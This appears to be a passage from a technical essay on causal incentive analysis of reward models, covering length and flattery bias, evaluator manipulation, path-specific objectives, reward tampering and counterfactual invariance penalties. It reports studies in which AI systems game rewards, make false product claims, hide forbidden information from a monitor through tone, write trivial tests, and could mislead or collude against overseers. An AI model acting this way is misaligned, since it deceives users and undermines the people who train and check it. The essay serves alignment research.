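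The labels are fair, and the model is the best possible one given its inputs. The gap arises because those inputs don't show whether a failed test reflects low aptitude or the bias of the test. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, if the designer can use any loss function, a graph admits introduced variation exactly when some requisite feature is d-connected to the group variable. For losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, where the best prediction is the expected label, introduced variation also requires that the group not be among the model's inputs and that it be d-connected to the utility given those inputs. Adding gender to the inputs therefore removes the incentive. In the music example, women who failed the initial test would get a prediction of 14% instead of 10%, and the two averages would be equal.

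The same graph describes padding if a writer's habit of padding replaces gender, correctness replaces aptitude, length replaces the initial test, and the label replaces the final test. The reward model then gives wordy writers higher average scores than terse ones, even though annotators treat them alike. Giving the reward model each writer's usual wordiness as an input would close that gap, but it would not remove the arrow from length to reward, which is a stronger requirement than equal averages across groups. A writer could still gain by padding one answer beyond their usual length, because the reward model would still count the extra words as evidence of correctness.

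The choice of loss function also affects how much a model's predictions differ between groups. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test. Because 80% of the men and 20% of the women have maths degrees, the men's pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher. A model trained with squared error reproduces that gap. A model trained only to maximize accuracy predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, which widens the gap to 60 points.

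Reward models are usually trained with a form of cross-entropy, one of the losses less prone to this problem. However, Ashurst and colleagues note that converting a graded prediction into a yes-or-no decision can reintroduce it. Best-of-N sampling does something similar by keeping only the top-scoring response, so a slight bonus for length can decide the choice whenever scores are otherwise close.

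### Training the policy

In the second problem, the reward model is already trained. The decision is now the response, which the policy chooses after observing the prompt, and the utility is the score. The arrows among the features and into the score stay the same, and the response has arrows to correctness, signs of correctness, length and flattery.

All four features lie on a directed path from the response to the score, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each. Correctness has no direct arrow into the score, so its paths run through the signs of correctness and through length. The policy can also produce those signs directly by adding citations and confident steps to a wrong answer. Under this graph, the policy can therefore gain by being correct or by looking correct, and the arrows don't make being correct the better option.

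Annotator bias has value of control, because the policy might score higher if the annotators had been fonder of praise. But there is no instrumental control incentive on it, because the labelling is over. Collecting new labels during training could create this incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al.) proposes objectives that ignore certain paths, partly because of a similar worry that systems that recommend content could shift their users' opinions.

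The two diagrams connect at the arrow from length to the score. A designer who looked only at the policy's diagram would see the incentive to pad but not its cause, which is that length was evidence of correctness in the training data.

### Strength, optimality and missing arrows

None of these tests measures how strong an incentive is. In the example with a noisy measurement of content, length had a weight of two-thirds. Cutting the variance of the measurement error to a hundredth reduces that weight to about 0.02, but the graph stays the same, so the tests give the same result.

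An incentive that the graph admits may be absent in practice. For each of their two criteria, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met it. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models when the loss counted only right and wrong predictions, and in 16% when the best prediction was the expected label. These results illustrate why a designer can use the arrows to rule out an incentive but needs data to confirm one, though random models are a poor guide to real reward models.

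The tests also describe optimal decision rules, but a trained model with too little data or capacity falls short of the optimum and may rely on a feature that no optimal rule needs. There can be several optimal rules, and the lack of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one of them ignores the feature.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show that this choice among optimal rules can matter a great deal. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather, including how sunny it was, which neither the system nor its developers measure. The reward can depend only on things the developers observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility. An honest system would report its own best estimate, but another possible system would report whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators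 make no mistakes during training, feedback cannot distinguish the two systems, and their answers differ only when the evaluators are wrong later. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. So even if a reward model's score had no forbidden arrows, it would not determine what the policy does outside its training conditions.

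The predictions also depend on whether the arrows are right. Carey gives an example in which the decision D is 0 or 1, a second variable W always equals D, and the utility is W + D. Someone could equally write the utility as 2D and leave out the arrow from W to the utility. Both versions predict the same observations under every decision rule, but only the first admits an instrumental control incentive on W.

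Whether the graph predicts an incentive can depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey considers a learning system that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and future reward is its utility, it has an incentive to control the future state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, its utility is the estimate, and its effect on the future state is a side effect. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases.

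Instrumental control incentives leave out side effects. Suppose flattery makes users overconfident, and overconfidence has no arrow into the score. The policy has no instrumental control incentive on overconfidence, but it will still increase overconfidence whenever flattery raises the score. Carey proposes a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal rule moves a variable more than a set amount from its value under some baseline rule. The graph admits an impact incentive whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even along separate paths. Overconfidence meets this condition, but so would almost everything else a response affects.

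Deleting a forbidden arrow may not remove the incentive either. If the reward model wrongly treated length as a sign of correctness, as the rubric grader described earlier did, the path response → length → signs of correctness → score would remain even without the arrow from length to the score.

Hiding a feature from the reward model can also create a new dependence. Ashurst and colleagues describe reviewers who give maths and statistics degrees the same 5 points but add a point for men and deduct one for women. A model that learns to predict their scores is given only the degree. Since 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, its best predictions are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now gives statistics degrees fewer points than maths degrees, which the reviewers never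 did. A reward model that cannot detect flattery could similarly use length in its place. Praise adds words, so longer answers would contain more of it on average, and the model would score them higher because the annotators liked praise.

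## Removing the incentive to influence the evaluator

Unlike a policy that trains on a finished reward model, many systems learn from people who are still giving feedback. A recommender trains on its users' clicks, and chatbot developers collect new ratings as the chatbot changes. These people belong in the optimisation graph, which gains this path:

response → evaluator's beliefs and mood → feedback

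The middle variable lies between the agent's decision and its utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it. A single interaction is enough to create this incentive. As Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in an essay on the Alignment Forum, people read a post before deciding whether to like it, so the post can change the mood in which they decide. Longer interactions strengthen the effect.

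The policy should be able to earn better feedback by improving its responses, but not by influencing the evaluator. The designer can't achieve this by disconnecting the evaluator, because the feedback also reflects how good the response is.

### Clicks and predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues analyse a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It observes a model of the user's original opinions and then chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's later opinions, and the clicks depend on the later opinions and the posts. Of these variables, only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the posts to the reward.

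Suppose the system fills a page with ten posts, either all measured or all polarising. Measured posts leave the user's opinions alone, while polarising ones make the user angry. The number of clicks depends on both the page and the reader:

| | Measured page | Polarising page |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with original opinions | 4 | 3 |
| Angry reader | 2 | 6 |

If the reward is the number of clicks, the measured page earns 4 and the polarising page earns 6, so the system makes the user angry. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the original user. The predicted number is 4 for the measured page and 3 for the polarising one. No path in the causal graph now runs from the user's later opinions to the reward. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would like.

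This redesign fails if the predicted clicks already include the effect of influencing the reader. A model trained on the logs of angry readers would predict 6 clicks for the polarising page, and the system would still show it. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own. That excludes the effect of earlier posts, but an inflammatory headline could still anger the reader before the click.

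An ordinary reward model has the same weakness. Annotators read each response before labelling it, so their labels reflect any influence the response had on them. The policy therefore has an incentive to write the kind of response that swayed them.

### Ignoring effects that pass through the user

Farquhar et al. generalise the redesign. They call part of the world *delicate* if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm and a reward for it is hard to specify. Political opinions are an example, since few designers would want to list the ones users should hold. A *path-specific objective* gives the agent no credit for effects that pass through a delicate variable. To score a candidate action a, the designer

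1. picks a default action ā, such as showing the measured page, and a policy for any later decisions;
2. works out Z_ā, the value that the delicate variable Z would take after the default action (here, the original opinions);
3. computes U(a, Z_ā), the utility that would follow if the agent took action a but Z had the value Z_ā.

The result is a nested counterfactual, because it inserts a value from one hypothetical situation into another. For the polarising page, it is 3, the number of clicks from a reader the page has not angered. The calculation cuts every arrow into the user's opinions from the posts or from anything the posts affect. It keeps the arrows from posts to clicks and from opinions to clicks, but uses the baseline opinions. When the agent makes only one decision, subtracting the utility of the default action gives Pearl's natural direct effect and doesn't change which action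 is best.

Simulating a trusted default policy is the most principled way to obtain Z_ā. Farquhar et al. also describe two shortcuts. The designer can apply a rule for how the variable usually changes or freeze it at its present value. The click predictor freezes it. Whichever method the designer uses, the baseline must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

An agent with this objective still responds when something else changes the delicate variable. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short route unless the agent pushes them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. An agent that scores its plans as if the person were still on the path takes the long route. When the researchers made this second agent act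 at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route, earning 1.43 points on average.

In another simulation, recommenders serve ten types of user. Users who click become more likely to return, and users grow more interested in the topics they see. Farquhar et al. treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a good service may fairly win loyalty. Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives caused little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. They slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because in this simulation seeing an article is enough to change a preference. Removing the incentive therefore protects users only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

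### Penalising change instead

An *impact measure* penalises the agent for changing the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add two terms to a recommender's reward. Both score the items a user chooses, one by the user's initial preferences and the other by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. In their simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 and −1.09 on the added terms. Training on all three lowered engagement by about 30%, to 5.28, and raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so these results do not show how common manipulation is in real systems.

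Under an impact penalty, the user's preferences still affect which items they choose, so those preferences remain on a path from the recommendations to the reward. The penalty changes the direction of the incentive, because the recommender can now gain by keeping preferences near the baseline. Suppose a user is about to take up chess because of a friend. A recommender with an impact penalty might gain by hiding posts about chess, whereas a path-specific objective would give it no credit for preventing the new interest. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that blindly minimising the distance from initial preferences would keep users' preferences static.

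Impact measures have an advantage when influence is accidental. They can penalise a feed for gradually narrowing to one topic, but a path-specific objective does not. Ward and colleagues note that a designer could combine the two, but this would bring back some of the incentive to prevent change.

### Feedback that changes the reward function

So far, feedback has supplied the reward without altering how the system computes it. Feedback can also update the reward function, and an agent may then gain by steering the updates. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that alter it. Optimal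 agents behave differently depending on which reward they maximise:

| Reward the agent maximises | Behaviour | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the function in force at each step pays | Makes the function reward both objects and collects both | Tamper with the function |
| Future states judged by today's function, allowing for later changes in its own behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Preserve today's function |
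| Future states judged by today's function, as if that function would govern all later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds | None on the function |
| The intended function, with feedback as evidence about it | Visits the user early, then gathers diamonds | Make feedback more informative |
| The function the user would have set had the agent followed a safe policy | Predicts that function and gathers diamonds | Learn more about that function |

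These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the graphs. For instance, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

An incentive to learn more can also be harmful, for example if the agent interrogates the user by force. An agent that treats feedback as evidence needs a formula for how the user's feedback depends on what the user wants, including when the agent has corrupted that feedback. It cannot learn this formula from data, because it never observes the intended reward. The counterfactual design in the last row avoids that problem, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

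Everitt and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem. A self-driving car might exploit a GPS fault so that it appears to have arrived, without changing its reward function. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about where it is, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs. A response that misleads an evaluator about the facts is more like the GPS fault than like a change in what the evaluator wants.

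The last two designs in the table are examples of *uninfluenceable* learning, which *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines precisely. The paper gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success in the adopted career is worth 10 points if it is banking and 1 if it is medicine. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Suppose the child loses an extra point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, for 9 points instead of 1, although the lost point makes asking her worse than asking the father under either reward function.

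A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift its expected result, which means that

Σ P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

where the sum runs over complete histories h of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average reward function the agent would learn from h. This condition still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and earns a point if white wins, or plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions. Each still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program now earns its point by losing, which is much easier.

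Uninfluenceable learning rules out the swap by making the reward function R depend only on the environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in but cannot change which reward function goes with it.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the reward itself. The designer can instead specify the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. In a grid version of the career example where both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary agent avoids asking them and goes for the banker's money. It scores −0.1 on the doctor's reward function, while an agent with a counterfactual objective scores 0.9. The drawback is that the designer must decide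 a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Giving the evaluator a helper

Designers can also try to make the evaluator harder to mislead. In *scalable oversight*, a second AI system, the helper, examines the response and warns the human about errors or manipulation before the human gives feedback. Ward and colleagues point out that the human's beliefs are still on a path from the response to the feedback. The helper adds another path, response → advice → feedback, so the policy has an incentive to mislead the helper as well. If the advice comes from inspecting the policy's internal computations, the policy has an incentive to obscure them. The helper and the policy might also collude against the human.

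A helper can still make the path much weaker, although the arrows don't show a path's strength. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people talked to a manipulative AI agent. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them. A policy trained against such warnings would still gain from any manipulation they missed.

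### Judging before or after the outcome

Evaluators often have to guess what will happen if someone follows the advice they are rating, and the advice can distort that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customer. When the customer gave a rating right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. Some assistants falsely claimed that products had certain features.

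In the alternative method, the simulated customer decides what to buy, learns from a simulation whether the product meets the requirement, and only then gives feedback. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so exaggeration cannot improve it. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with the alternative method. Once buyers knew whether their purchase met the requirement, the first assistant had an average rating of 2.65 and a regret rate of 64%, while the second had an average rating of 3.71 and a regret rate of 23%.

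By contrast, *MONA* recommends that approval never depend on observed outcomes. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Training each step only on its own reward prevented this. But the hidden signal returned when the researchers based approval of the rewriting on a frozen model's subsequent decision.

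In another experiment, a model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but trivial tests. With the step-by-step method, the model earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The two methods block different paths. Showing outcomes to evaluators stops a response from earning approval by creating false expectations, but it rewards any plan that produces a good-looking outcome, including plans the evaluator doesn't understand. Hiding outcomes removes that reward, but the response can still influence the approver's beliefs. *MONA* therefore cannot prevent sycophancy, which takes only one step. The paper argues that this is acceptable because single-step hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones. Both papers used models from 2024 or earlier, so the trade-off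 for much more capable systems remains uncertain.

### Modelling the evaluator

A designer needs a causal model of the evaluator to hold the evaluator's beliefs at a baseline, because nobody can observe the nested counterfactual directly. Farquhar et al. note that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions, although a simulation can supply them.

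Current models of people are rough. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that the belief changes language models predicted correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for only 9% to 25% of the variation. The predictions also had systematic errors in the size of the changes. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a learned user model ranked the recommenders correctly but was least accurate about the one that moved its users furthest from the baselines. That recommender had trained without penalties, and the model estimated its total score at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52.

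A badly chosen baseline can also defeat the method. Suppose the company in the click example already shows the polarising page and uses it as the baseline. The baseline reader is then angry and would click on 2 measured posts or 6 polarising ones, so the path-specific objective favours the polarising page. Carroll and colleagues' random recommender does not build in the current system's influence in this way, but they offer it only as an approximation to how preferences would develop if people could consider all the available content for themselves.

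Even with a good model and a sensible baseline, an agent can cause harm that it has no incentive to cause. Farquhar et al. give the example of a user whose present opinions make radicalising content the most interesting to them. An agent with a path-specific objective would recommend that content, because the user would click on it even if their opinions never changed.

For an assistant that answers factual questions, even drawing the delicate variable is difficult. Sound and misleading explanations both earn approval by changing what the evaluator believes. Holding all of the evaluator's beliefs at their baseline would remove the reward for both, so the designer would have to specify which beliefs a response is allowed to change.

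## Turning a forbidden arrow into a training penalty

Many unintended features, possibly including length, are easier to specify than an evaluator's beliefs, because the designer wants the score to ignore them. If a developer had a short and a long version of every response, otherwise identical, training could push the reward model to score both alike. But preference data usually contain only one version, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to write the response that would have existed at half the length. Their method uses the causal graph instead. If a reward model ignores a feature, the graph may imply a certain statistical pattern in its scores, and training can penalise departures from that pattern.

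### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, developed the approach for text classifiers. Let f be a model that predicts a label Y from an input X, and let Z be a feature that should not influence the prediction. X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything that Z does not cause left unchanged. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

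f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases with probability zero. For a reward model, X is the prompt and response, and f(X) is the score.

Changing Z also changes everything Z causes, so the definition of invariance concerns Z's total effect. The specification graph for the factual assistant forbade only the direct effect of length, so a score that met that specification would not be invariant to length. Invariance is the right requirement only for a feature that should not affect the score either directly or through other variables.

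Veitch and colleagues divide the input text into three parts by its causal relations, instead of listing everything in it that might matter. Suppose Y is the number of people who vote a product review helpful and Z is the review's sentiment.

- The *Z-free part* is whatever Z does not affect, such as the topic.
- The *Y-free part* has no causal link to the label. Exclamation marks might belong here.
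- The *shared part* has a causal link to both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, and the detail makes the review more helpful.

A model is invariant to Z exactly when its output depends only on the Z-free part. We can use this fact without knowing what that part contains. If the graph implies that the Z-free part is independent of Z, then the output of every invariant model must also be independent of Z, and we can test for this independence with ordinary data.

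### Three cases and two conditions

The pattern to look for depends on how the label came about. Veitch and colleagues prove a result for each of three cases.

In the first, the label comes before the text. A film reviewer settles on a star rating Y and then writes a review to explain it, and Z is the genre. If fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than horror fans do, genre and rating correlate. The Z-free part of the review reflects the rating, so it correlates with genre as well. Among reviews with the same rating, this association disappears. An invariant model must therefore satisfy

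f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which means that its output is independent of Z among cases with the same label.

In the second case, the text comes first, and Y and Z may have a common cause. Shoppers read a review and then decide whether to vote for it. If book reviews are more positive than others, and book buyers also vote more readily, the type of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes. Every path between the Z-free part and Z now runs into the label from both sides, so the label is a collider and the paths transmit nothing. The condition is

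f(X) ⊥ Z

without holding the label fixed. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would open those paths and create an association.

In the third case, the text also comes first, but the association between Y and Z comes from selection rather than a common cause. Suppose a dataset keeps a review only if it is positive or has many votes. Any negative review in the data must then have many votes, so its Z-free part is probably good. Holding the votes fixed removes this association, so the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This condition follows only if the association is *purely spurious*, meaning that, given Z and the Z-free part, the rest of the text provides no further information about Y. Otherwise Z could also affect the votes through the text, and holding the votes fixed would open that path.

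Fairness researchers already had names for both conditions. When Z is a protected attribute such as race, f(X) ⊥ Z is *demographic parity* and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is *equalised odds*, while invariance amounts to counterfactual fairness. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the group criterion matching counterfactual fairness depends on the causal graph. In one of its examples, race affects whether the authorities record and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. Under the paper's assumptions, a predictor trained on such records is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. The matching criterion is equalised odds if the data are selected by label, and calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X), if they are selected by the inputs. A predictor can't normally satisfy all three criteria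 at once, so the causal graph gives a designer a reason to choose one.

### Identical data, different invariant scores

A small calculation shows how much that choice matters. Let quality Q and length Z be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.6. The reward model's inputs are the exact length Z and a noisy reading of quality, Q + n, where the noise n has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. To keep the arithmetic simple, the training target is Q itself.

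The best linear fit puts weight 0.39 on the reading and 0.37 on length. To make the score independent of length, training has to remove the covariance between the two. The reading has a covariance of 0.6 with length, so the score must subtract 0.6 times the length from the reading. To make the score independent of length given quality, training has to drop length altogether, because at a fixed quality the reading varies only through its noise.

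The last two columns of the table show how much each score changes when someone makes an answer one unit longer.

| Score | Formula | Correlation with quality | Change if quality causes length | Change if length causes quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.39 × reading + 0.37 × length | 0.78 | +0.37 | +0.60 |
| Independent of length | 0.39 × (reading − 0.6 × length) | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Independent of length given quality | 0.50 × reading | 0.71 | 0 | +0.30 |

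Suppose first that quality causes length, because thorough answers take more words. Padding an answer then changes neither its quality nor the reading, and only the score that ignores length stays the same. The score that is statistically independent of length is lower for long answers, including those that are long because they are good, which is why its correlation with quality is so low.

Now suppose that length causes quality, because extra words leave room for explanation. Each added unit of length raises quality by 0.6, and the reading rises with it. A score based on the reading alone also rises, so it is not invariant to length. Subtracting 0.6 times the length from the reading cancels that increase and makes the score invariant.

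Quality, length and the reading have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a larger sample would not help a developer decide which score is invariant.

The second case also shows that invariance may be the wrong goal. When length causes quality, the best fit adds 0.60 points for each extra unit of length, which is exactly how much that unit improves the answer. A designer whose graph allows length to raise the score by improving the answer would want to keep that reward.

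With a real reward model, nobody records the true quality Q. Suppose quality causes length, and training instead holds fixed an annotator's rating that is as noisy as the reading. Making the score independent of length given the rating then means subtracting 0.37 times the length from the reading. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.60 with quality and still penalizes padding, though less than the score that is unconditionally independent of length. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of problem as the main limitation of their method. If Z and the Z-free part have a common cause, the penalty removes more information than it should.

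### Why independence is not enough

Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for the forbidden arrow to be absent. For example, the reward model described earlier favours long answers on technical prompts and short ones on casual prompts. If it gives 1 point to the answers it favours and 0 to the rest, and both kinds of prompt are equally common at every length, then half of the long answers score 1, and so do half of the short ones. The score is therefore independent of length, but changing any answer from long to short, or from short to long, would change its score.

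Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same construction, with coin tosses, to prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often the output would change if Z changed. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if none of its inputs depends on Z. If Z affects every input, only a constant function is invariant. This matters when Z is length, because shortening a response changes nearly everything else a model could measure about it.

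Veitch and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is that independence is a property of a whole distribution, whereas invariance concerns each item. The second is that a feature can affect the output without any visible association, for example if the training data lack some values of Z or if an omitted variable affects both Z and the input.

Anthis and Veitch derive their equivalence by assuming that causal effects never cancel exactly. That may be reasonable for data that no one has tuned, but training with a penalty favors such cancellations. For example, when quality causes length, the length-independent score in the table has zero correlation with length because a negative effect of length cancels the positive association between length and the reading.

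Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) give one positive result in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. They prove that a suitable independence condition guarantees a weaker form of invariance, in which changing Z leaves the distribution of outputs the same among items with the same observed characteristics. They assume that each observation determines the background noise that produced it. They call this assumption strong and untestable, and point out that any method that guarantees invariance from observational data needs a comparable assumption.

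### Measuring and penalising dependence

Training needs a number that says how far the scores are from independence. A difference in average scores is not enough, because two groups can have the same average and different spreads. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole distributions. It looks for the function g that best tells them apart:

MMD(P, P′) = max over g of ( E[g(s)] − E[g(t)] )

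where s is a score drawn from P, t is a score drawn from P′, and g comes from a set of smooth functions of limited size. No search is necessary in practice, because the square of this quantity equals

E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 · E[k(s, t)]

where s′ and t′ are second draws from the same distributions. The kernel k measures how close two scores are. A common choice is exp(−(s − t)²/2h²), which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by h. If scores tend to be closer to others from their own group than to those from the other group, the MMD is positive. With this kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

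For a feature with two values, the *unconditional penalty* is the MMD between the scores of items with Z = 0 and those with Z = 1. The *conditional penalty* is the sum of the same MMD computed separately for each value of the label. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the chosen penalty, so λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up. Splitting the data by label works for preference data, where a response either won or lost, but not for labels on a continuous scale. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) offers a measure of conditional dependence for continuous labels.

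Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, an early language model, using Amazon reviews. In one experiment they attached meaningless suffixes to common words so that the suffixes correlated with the star rating, then swapped them. The rating comes before the text, so under their theory the conditional penalty is the better choice. It reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the unconditional penalty.

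The mismatch was more harmful in a second experiment, in which the model predicted whether a product was in the clothing category and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swap. On helpfulness votes, where the text comes before the votes, the unconditional penalty was the one that helped. An ordinary model did worse than chance on those votes after the researchers reversed the association between sentiment and votes.

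Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant model on the training data remains the best invariant model after such a shift. The theorem covers changes in a common cause or in how the data were selected. It does not apply to a policy that pads its answers, because padding changes length directly. A fully invariant score would still not reward padding, but a score that is merely independent of length might.

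### A penalty for reward models

Wang and colleagues bring this method to reward models. For features with many values, such as length, they sort responses into M bins and add

λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

to the usual prediction error, where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. Their length experiment used up to 30 bins and batches of 128 pairs, which leaves eight or nine responses per bin on average, so each estimate of the MMD is rough.

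Their derivation uses a single graph, in which the true reward and the unintended feature both have arrows into the preference label. Veitch and colleagues' graph has no direct arrow from Z to the label, but the unconditional independence condition still holds if one is added, because the label is still a collider. The derivation's graph also resembles Anthis and Veitch's crime records example, where the label is a biased measurement of something the designer cares about. Both comparisons support f(X) ⊥ Z, as long as nothing else links the feature to the Z-free part.

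They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They justify it on practical grounds, since developers mostly care about a model's ability to produce chosen responses, but their graph does not support it. Suppose annotators like flattery, and flattery is unrelated to quality. A flattering response needs less quality to win, so the flattering winners are worse on average than the other winners. The flattering losers are also worse on average than the other losers, because they lost despite the advantage of flattery. A score that reflected quality alone would therefore be lower on average for flattering responses in both groups. The conditional penalty would push the reward model to close this gap by giving points for flattery.

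#### Sycophancy

The first experiment seems to contradict this argument. Wang and colleagues took 1,727 questions and had the user suggest the correct answer but say they were unsure. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained reward models and used each to train a policy based on the 2024 model Llama-3 8B. They sampled 50 responses from each policy for every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%, averaged over three training runs.

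The way the data was built can explain the ranking. The phrase was added after the label was fixed, so the arrow runs from the label to the phrase, as with the film reviewer. A reward model that gave 1 point to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without. This perfect model would incur the unconditional penalty but not the conditional one. When real annotators enjoy flattery, the arrow runs from the phrase to the label, so the result is weak evidence that the conditional penalty would work on their labels.

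The measure is also strict, because a prompt stops counting if even one of its 50 responses omits the phrase. If every response contained the phrase independently and with the same probability, a result of 19.78% would mean that about 97% of responses still had it. If that probability varied widely between prompts, the true share could be far lower. And since the user's suggestion was correct, the experiment measures a verbal habit and doesn't show whether the policy would agree with a false claim.

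#### Concept bias

The second experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Wang and colleagues filtered each dataset so that every positive review involved a particular concept, such as food on Yelp. The prompt asked for the review's sentiment, and the chosen and rejected responses were the right and wrong classifications. The table averages results over the three concepts tested on each site. Accuracy is measured on reviews that involve the concept. Bias is how strongly the model favours one classification when the concept appears, regardless of which one it favours.

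| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | Accuracy | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The conditional penalty left less bias on all three sites, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy by about 16 points, to 57.6%. With two possible answers, that is not far from guessing, and a model that guesses has no bias. On Amazon, the conditional penalty raised accuracy by 15 points, while the unconditional one slightly lowered it.

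The set-up explains part of the difference in bias. Both responses to a review share its concept, so the concept is independent of which response won. Independence given the label therefore implies independence without it, which makes the conditional penalty the stricter of the two.

The unconditional penalty can miss a reward model's dependence on the concept. Suppose a model gives "positive" 1 point and "negative" −1 when a review involves food, and does the opposite when it doesn't. Half of the scores are 1 and half are −1 in both groups, so the unconditional penalty is zero, even though the concept is the only feature of the review that affects the scores. The conditional penalty detects the problem. Reviews that don't involve food are all negative in this dataset, so their chosen responses all score 1, while the chosen responses to negative food reviews score −1.

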